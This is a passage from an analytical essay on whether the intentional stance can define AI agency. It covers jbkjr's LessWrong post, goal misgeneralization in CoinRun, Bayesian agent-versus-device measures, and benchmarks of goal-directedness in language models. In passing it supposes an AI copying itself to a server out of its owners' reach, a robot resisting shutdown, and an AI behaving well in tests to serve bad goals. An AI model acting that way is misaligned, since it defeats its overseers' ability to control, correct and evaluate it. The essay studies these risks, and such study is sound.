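On this view, a mechanical description of a system and one in terms of beliefs and goals can both be true. A computer is electricity flowing through chips, and it is also running a spreadsheet. List tests whether the higher-level description helps explain an action by asking what made the difference to it. If he raises his arm to vote yes in a committee, he would not have raised it without the intention to vote yes, and with that intention he would have raised it even if his neurons had been in a slightly different state.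 The intention therefore explains the action better than the exact state of his brain does. An AI has control over its actions, in List's sense, if its goals and representations sometimes explain what it does better than its low-level states do. List holds that free will requires only intentional agency, a choice between alternatives and this kind of control.

Simple machines are a problem for List too. He denies that thermostats and chess computers have free will, because we can explain what they do without mentioning choice. A chess computer moves from each position to the next by a fixed rule. But he admits in a footnote that if we can't state that rule without mentioning the program's objective, our explanation may still involve choice. He also says that the case for free will is stronger for a complex AI because other explanations are "practically infeasible". But that depends on who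 is explaining, since a sufficiently intelligent Martian would find people no harder to explain than the chess computer.

List can answer that question in a way that jbkjr can't. If the stance is only evidence, then Martians and engineers may have different evidence about the same fact, just as a doctor with a scanner and one without may differ about a patient. But List then has to explain what the fact is. He says that an agent has internal states that work as beliefs and desires, which largely returns him to a cognitive definition like Ngo's.

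### Seeing ourselves as agents

The question of whether an AI is *really* an agent appeals to us partly because each of us seems to know what real agency is like. The post's other main conclusion is meant to remove that comparison. If our sense of our own agency comes from one part of the mind taking the intentional stance towards other parts, as jbkjr argues, then we attribute beliefs and desires to ourselves by much the same process that we use on other people. According to jbkjr, the thoughts we observe are "external" to whatever part of the mind observes them, or we could not observe them at all.

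Dennett's only point here is that intelligent beings can't help taking the intentional stance towards themselves. People can think of their own bodies as physical systems, but they must also see themselves as having beliefs and aims, because anyone who observes, theorises and predicts already does. His claim is about people and does not mention parts of brains.

The post presents jbkjr's neuroscience as a hunch and offers no experiments to support it. It suggests that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, models the whole system as an agent, using signals from the striatum, a deeper region that jbkjr says provides something like a score for how well things are going. Our conscious goals would be part of that model. Another module would put the beliefs it attributes to the mind into words. Shah, summarising the post, gave a more general reason to expect something like this: a system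 usually can't model itself in full detail, so an approximate model in terms of beliefs and goals makes a lot of sense.

This seems to lead to a regress. If taking the stance means treating something as an agent, then the part of the mind that takes it looks like a small agent itself, and some further part would have to take the stance towards that. jbkjr can stop the regress by saying that the part only computes a simplified model and needs no beliefs of its own, but then "taking the stance" does not mean quite what it means when a person does it. On this point, a commenter, Blake H., recommended John McDowell, a philosopher and critic of Dennett who distinguishes explaining what people do from explaining the mechanisms that enable them to do it.

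Even if jbkjr is right about the brain, the conclusion concerns our *sense* of agency. A person may learn that she is tall by the same method she uses to judge other people's height, but her height does not depend on the method. The argument does remove the assumption that introspection gives us an example of genuine agency to compare with the machine. The same process might also occur in AI. Shimi, commenting on a draft, thought that an AI that had to model people would find the intentional stance very useful and would then be close to applying it to itself, especially if its training data included stories of people treating machines that way.

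Alex Flint, who reviewed the post for LessWrong's 2021 retrospective, thought this was its best point. Flint wrote that many people will skip the post because they believe they already understand the intentional stance, and that in many cases this is a mistake, because the idea is "most potent when applied to ourselves". In Flint's reading, it is neither true that we really are agents nor true that we really are not. Flint also found the post padded with remarks about itself, but objected more to its lack of guidance on what follows if "agency is in the eye of the beholder", since people still have to decide what to do about powerful AI.

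jbkjr does say that what we care about in the end is the effect of a system's behaviour on the world, and that is the beginning of an answer. If an AI copies itself to a server that its owners can't reach, it has done so whichever stance they take, and they have the same reasons to prevent it. But they can no longer first establish that the AI is an agent and then infer from the word that it will try to escape.

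## Whether the stance predicts an AI in new situations

Assuming that a program wants to win can predict its moves in a familiar game but fail when the rules change. Suppose one noughts and crosses program reads the rules and the position, works through every possible continuation, and picks the best move against a perfect opponent. Another program looks up the same moves in a table that covers every position. The assumption predicts both programs equally well until the rules change so that three in a row loses. The first program still plays perfectly, but the second keeps playing the moves in its table and, as Shah notes in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, will lose to any minimally competent opponent.

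Shah used these players to explain that when people attribute a goal to a system, they are predicting how it will behave in circumstances it has not met. Like the twitching robot's copied utility function, the goal of following its table lets us predict nothing about the second program that isn't already in the table. The claim that a coffee-fetching robot will resist being switched off is also a prediction about a new situation.

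In the comments on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Shah questioned whether its account of agency could support arguments for AI risk. People who make these arguments claim that an AI will do something after its release that nobody has seen it do, and that humans may go extinct as a result. They usually explain this by saying that the AI will be an agent with the wrong goal. But if "agent" just means something the intentional stance predicts reliably, this only restates what it was meant to explain. The stance may have worked in every situation so far, but none of those involved human extinction. Shah thought the post gave a good account of the human concept of agency, and that anyone who accepted it should conclude that AI risk "wasn't actually about agency". The argument for AI risk would then need other support, such as details of how the system works, extrapolation from observed trends,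 or an analysis of what kinds of solution a training method tends to find.

jbkjr replied that "reliably predictable" need not mean predictable in the situations already observed. We could require the model of the system's beliefs and desires to hold in new situations as well. To build a model that does, we would want it to follow the real causes of the behaviour as closely as possible, which takes further assumptions about how the system thinks and learns. jbkjr regarded these as additions to the intentional stance, which still explains what we mean by an agent and so what the additions have to show. Shah agreed with all of it.

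The agreement weakens the post more than either of them mentioned. Under jbkjr's crude definition, the player with the table counted as an agent until the rules changed, for anyone who had not seen the table, but the stricter definition in the reply never counts it as one, however many games it wins. The stricter definition is more useful for safety, but an observer can't apply it just by watching the system's usual behavior. As with Block's conversation machine, the observer has to give the system more varied tests or look inside it.

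### Which goal to assume

Ngo had raised a related difficulty in 2020, arguing that the stance yields predictions only if you already know roughly what goals the system is likely to have. We know this for other people and for familiar machines, but not for a neural network with a trillion parameters. Ngo wanted a theory of agency that would explain how far our ideas about goals apply to such a network. Shimi answered that goals can be stated briefly, so there are not very many to consider. jbkjr concedes a good part of Ngo's point in a footnote about the circularity of Dennett's rules.

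Shimi's answer rules out goals that take as long to describe as the twitching robot's, but it doesn't help when two short goals fit the same behaviour. This happened in an experiment with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Only the coin earned a reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "it wants the coin" and "it wants to reach the end" predicted the training games equally well. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the network generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as competently as before.

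Someone following Dennett's rules would have considered the network's purpose, which was to collect coins, and so picked the wrong goal. Anyone who assumed the other goal could still have used the intentional stance to predict the network's behavior in the new levels, but nobody could have learned from the training games which goal to assume.

Even "reach the end" was ambiguous, since it could mean moving right or getting to the wall at the end of each level. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the network went straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the network's critic, an internal component that estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. Someone who inferred the goal from these estimates would have wrongly expected the network to stop there.

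A later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows that a score can also mislead when there is no baseline to compare it with. The trained player got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels, but a baseline player got it in 55.50 per cent, since a coin is often in the way. The small difference may only mean that the trained player was better at staying alive, not that it was interested in coins.

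Langosco and colleagues found that the network did much better when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Shah and several co-authors repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that if coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the network would afterwards go for them anywhere in the level. Someone who knew how the designers had placed the coins could therefore have better predicted what the network would do in new levels than someone who had only watched it play. Shah had asked for this kind of extra information.

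jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, had described this research on LessWrong ten weeks before *Grokking the Intentional Stance* appeared. The post does not use the case, although it would have made Shah's objection hard to miss.

### Turning the stance into a calculation

Shimi had another complaint about the stance, which was that it gives no way to compute how goal-directed a system is. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already proposed one. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. An "agent" pursues some goal, more or less efficiently. A "device" responds to its inputs by a fixed rule, perhaps with occasional errors. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

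P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) × P(agent) / [P(path | agent) × P(agent) + P(path | device) × P(device)]

Suppose a triangle moves across a grid, and before watching it you think "agent" and "device" equally likely. If an agent would take the path you see with probability 0.02 and a device with probability 0.005, the probability of "agent" is

0.02 × 0.5 / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 0.5) = 0.8.

An observer who initially gave "agent" a probability of 0.2 would raise it to 0.5 after seeing the same path. The calculation is observer-relative in this sense, as its inventors intended, but two observers with the same starting assumptions must get the same answer.

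In their experiments, the grid contained walls and four coloured balloons. An agent's goal had to be one of the balloons. A device chose its next move from its last move and whatever was in the square ahead, which allows about 280 trillion different rules. Each explanation has to spread its probability over all the goals or rules it allows, so allowing more of them leaves less probability for each. Orseau and colleagues gave the two explanations equal probability at the start and tested six kinds of path.

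| Path | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|
| Running in circles | Almost 0 |
| Straight to a balloon | 0.999 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Almost 1 |
| Turning whenever there is a wall ahead | Almost 0 |
| Towards one balloon, then off to another | Almost 1 |
| Random moves | 0.08 |

These results mostly agree with common sense, and the third is a real achievement, since an inefficient agent is still recognisably an agent. They also depend on which goals and behaviour the experimenters allowed an agent to have. The triangle following the walls might be said to want to avoid them, but the list of possible goals did not include that one. For the fifth path, Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their minds. Without that assumption, the path looks more like the work of a device.

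The calculation also updates the probability of each goal as the triangle moves, so it can predict where the triangle will go next. But when the triangle was in a corridor that led towards several balloons, no single balloon stood out as its goal. The coin experiment had the same problem throughout training, because the AI's behaviour fit more than one goal.

Langosco and colleagues later applied the calculation to a small grid of their own. For a player that reliably reached a goal in a fixed place, the probability of "agent" was 0.9999. They then considered three ways such a player might behave when the start or the goal moved. If it found the goal wherever it was, or went efficiently to where the goal used to be, the probability was again 0.9999. If it had memorised one route and moved at random anywhere else, the probability fell to 0.07. All three fit the original behaviour, so a probability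 near 1 in familiar conditions did not show that the player would behave like an agent in new ones, or what it would pursue if it did.

### When the goal is known

Knowing the goal would not be enough either, because what a system does also depends on what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much an observer can still infer. Its assumptions favour the intentional stance. The AI always chooses the action it expects to do best according to its internal model of cause and effect, and in the training environment that model exactly predicts the results of every action. The observer can see those results and knows what the AI is trying to maximise.

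Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Its users now want to use it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular level. The paper gives two models of how the treatments and blood pressure interact, and the success rates below follow from these models.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| In training, under both models | 40% | 60% |
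| With the second drug, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

The two models make the same predictions for everything in the training data, including how results vary with blood pressure, but different predictions for patients whose blood pressure the drug has changed. The data contain no such patients. An AI that has learned the first model will prescribe B and one that has learned the second will prescribe A, even though both want the same thing and are perfectly rational.

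In this example, past behaviour still shows that the AI cannot expect A to beat B by more than 40 percentage points. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer who knows what will be changed can rule out an action, and show that watching the AI in several environments narrows the possibilities. But if the observer and the AI know only that part of the environment will change, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any action, whatever the AI has done before. The observer can also rule out less if the AI has learned to pursue a stand-in for the intended goal, as the CoinRun network did. If the observer knows nothing about how the stand-in relates to the intended goal, past behaviour rules out nothing.

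These proofs make jbkjr's point about further assumptions precise and show that it applies even to an ideally rational agent. But they don't rule out prediction. We predict people in new situations all the time, presumably because we can assume a lot about how they think the world works.

### Measuring goals in language models

Some philosophers doubt that there is anything objective here to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, consider a mouse that may or may not be looking for cheese in a maze. One recent measure counts the mouse as goal-directed to the extent that "it is trying to get the cheese" predicts its movements. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is as good as any other, so aimless wandering is indistinguishable from a perfect search. If there is cheese, it is unclear how specifically to describe the goal, since the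 mouse might want this piece, any piece, or anything that stops it being hungry. If a second mouse also wants the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

Rajcic and Søgaard are no more hopeful about identifying a system's goals from its internals. A mouse might find cheese by searching for something yellow, without representing cheese. Different systems can also pursue the same goal by different internal means. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 very simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about larger systems, because researchers usually study a network's activity while it runs, which can be much easier to interpret than its weights.

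They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a particular model fits a system. Dennett could accept most of this and reply that the fit is an objective fact. The problem of detail is more serious, and is a general form of the coin problem. An experimenter can offer the mouse a lemon to test whether it wants cheese or something yellow, but must first think of that test.

Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to observe AI systems in realistic simulations, without first deciding what the systems' goals are. This is useful because it turns some new situations into observed ones. They admit that it is uncertain how well a simulation matches real life. An AI with bad goals might also behave well in a test because doing so serves those goals, so good behaviour there would not establish how it would behave elsewhere.

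Meanwhile, other researchers have gone ahead and measured. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, a group that included Shah, wanted to separate what a model can do from how fully it applies itself. They define goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (best result the model's abilities allow − random result).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy, so a careful builder would take several. The researchers also tested each model on measuring alone, to find out how well it could do it. If a model would build a 15 cm tower by choosing at random and a 17 cm tower by using its abilities fully, it scores 0.5 for building a 16 cm tower.

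The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025, on four tasks with three to five blocks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. No model scored full marks on the tasks that required measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

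The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is modest evidence that goal-directedness carries over to new situations. But all four tasks involved stacking blocks, and Everitt and colleagues say they would like to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields. They also measured only how hard a model worked at the goal in its instructions. A model that skimped on measurements may have been pursuing some other aim from its training, such as finishing quickly, but we can't tell from its score.

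Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, changed the situation more deliberately. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. Then they rotated or reflected the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference to how well the model did. Someone who predicted its moves by assuming that it wanted to reach the goal square could have kept doing so after the changes.

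Some grids also contained keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its few wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key about two-thirds of the time.

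Arghal and colleagues suspect the model learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, an observer would need to know about that text to expect the detours, since the instructions mentioned only one goal.

The researchers also trained a second network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. It identified around 70 per cent of the squares correctly, and usually placed the model and the goal within a square or two of their true positions. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This looks like Dennett's special explanation for a false belief, in which the model wanted to reach the goal but was mistaken about where things were. Some of those matches must be luck, because two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid. The researchers also haven't shown that the model uses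 this map to choose its moves. Its moves did not change when they altered its internal activity at a single layer, at the points where they had read the map.
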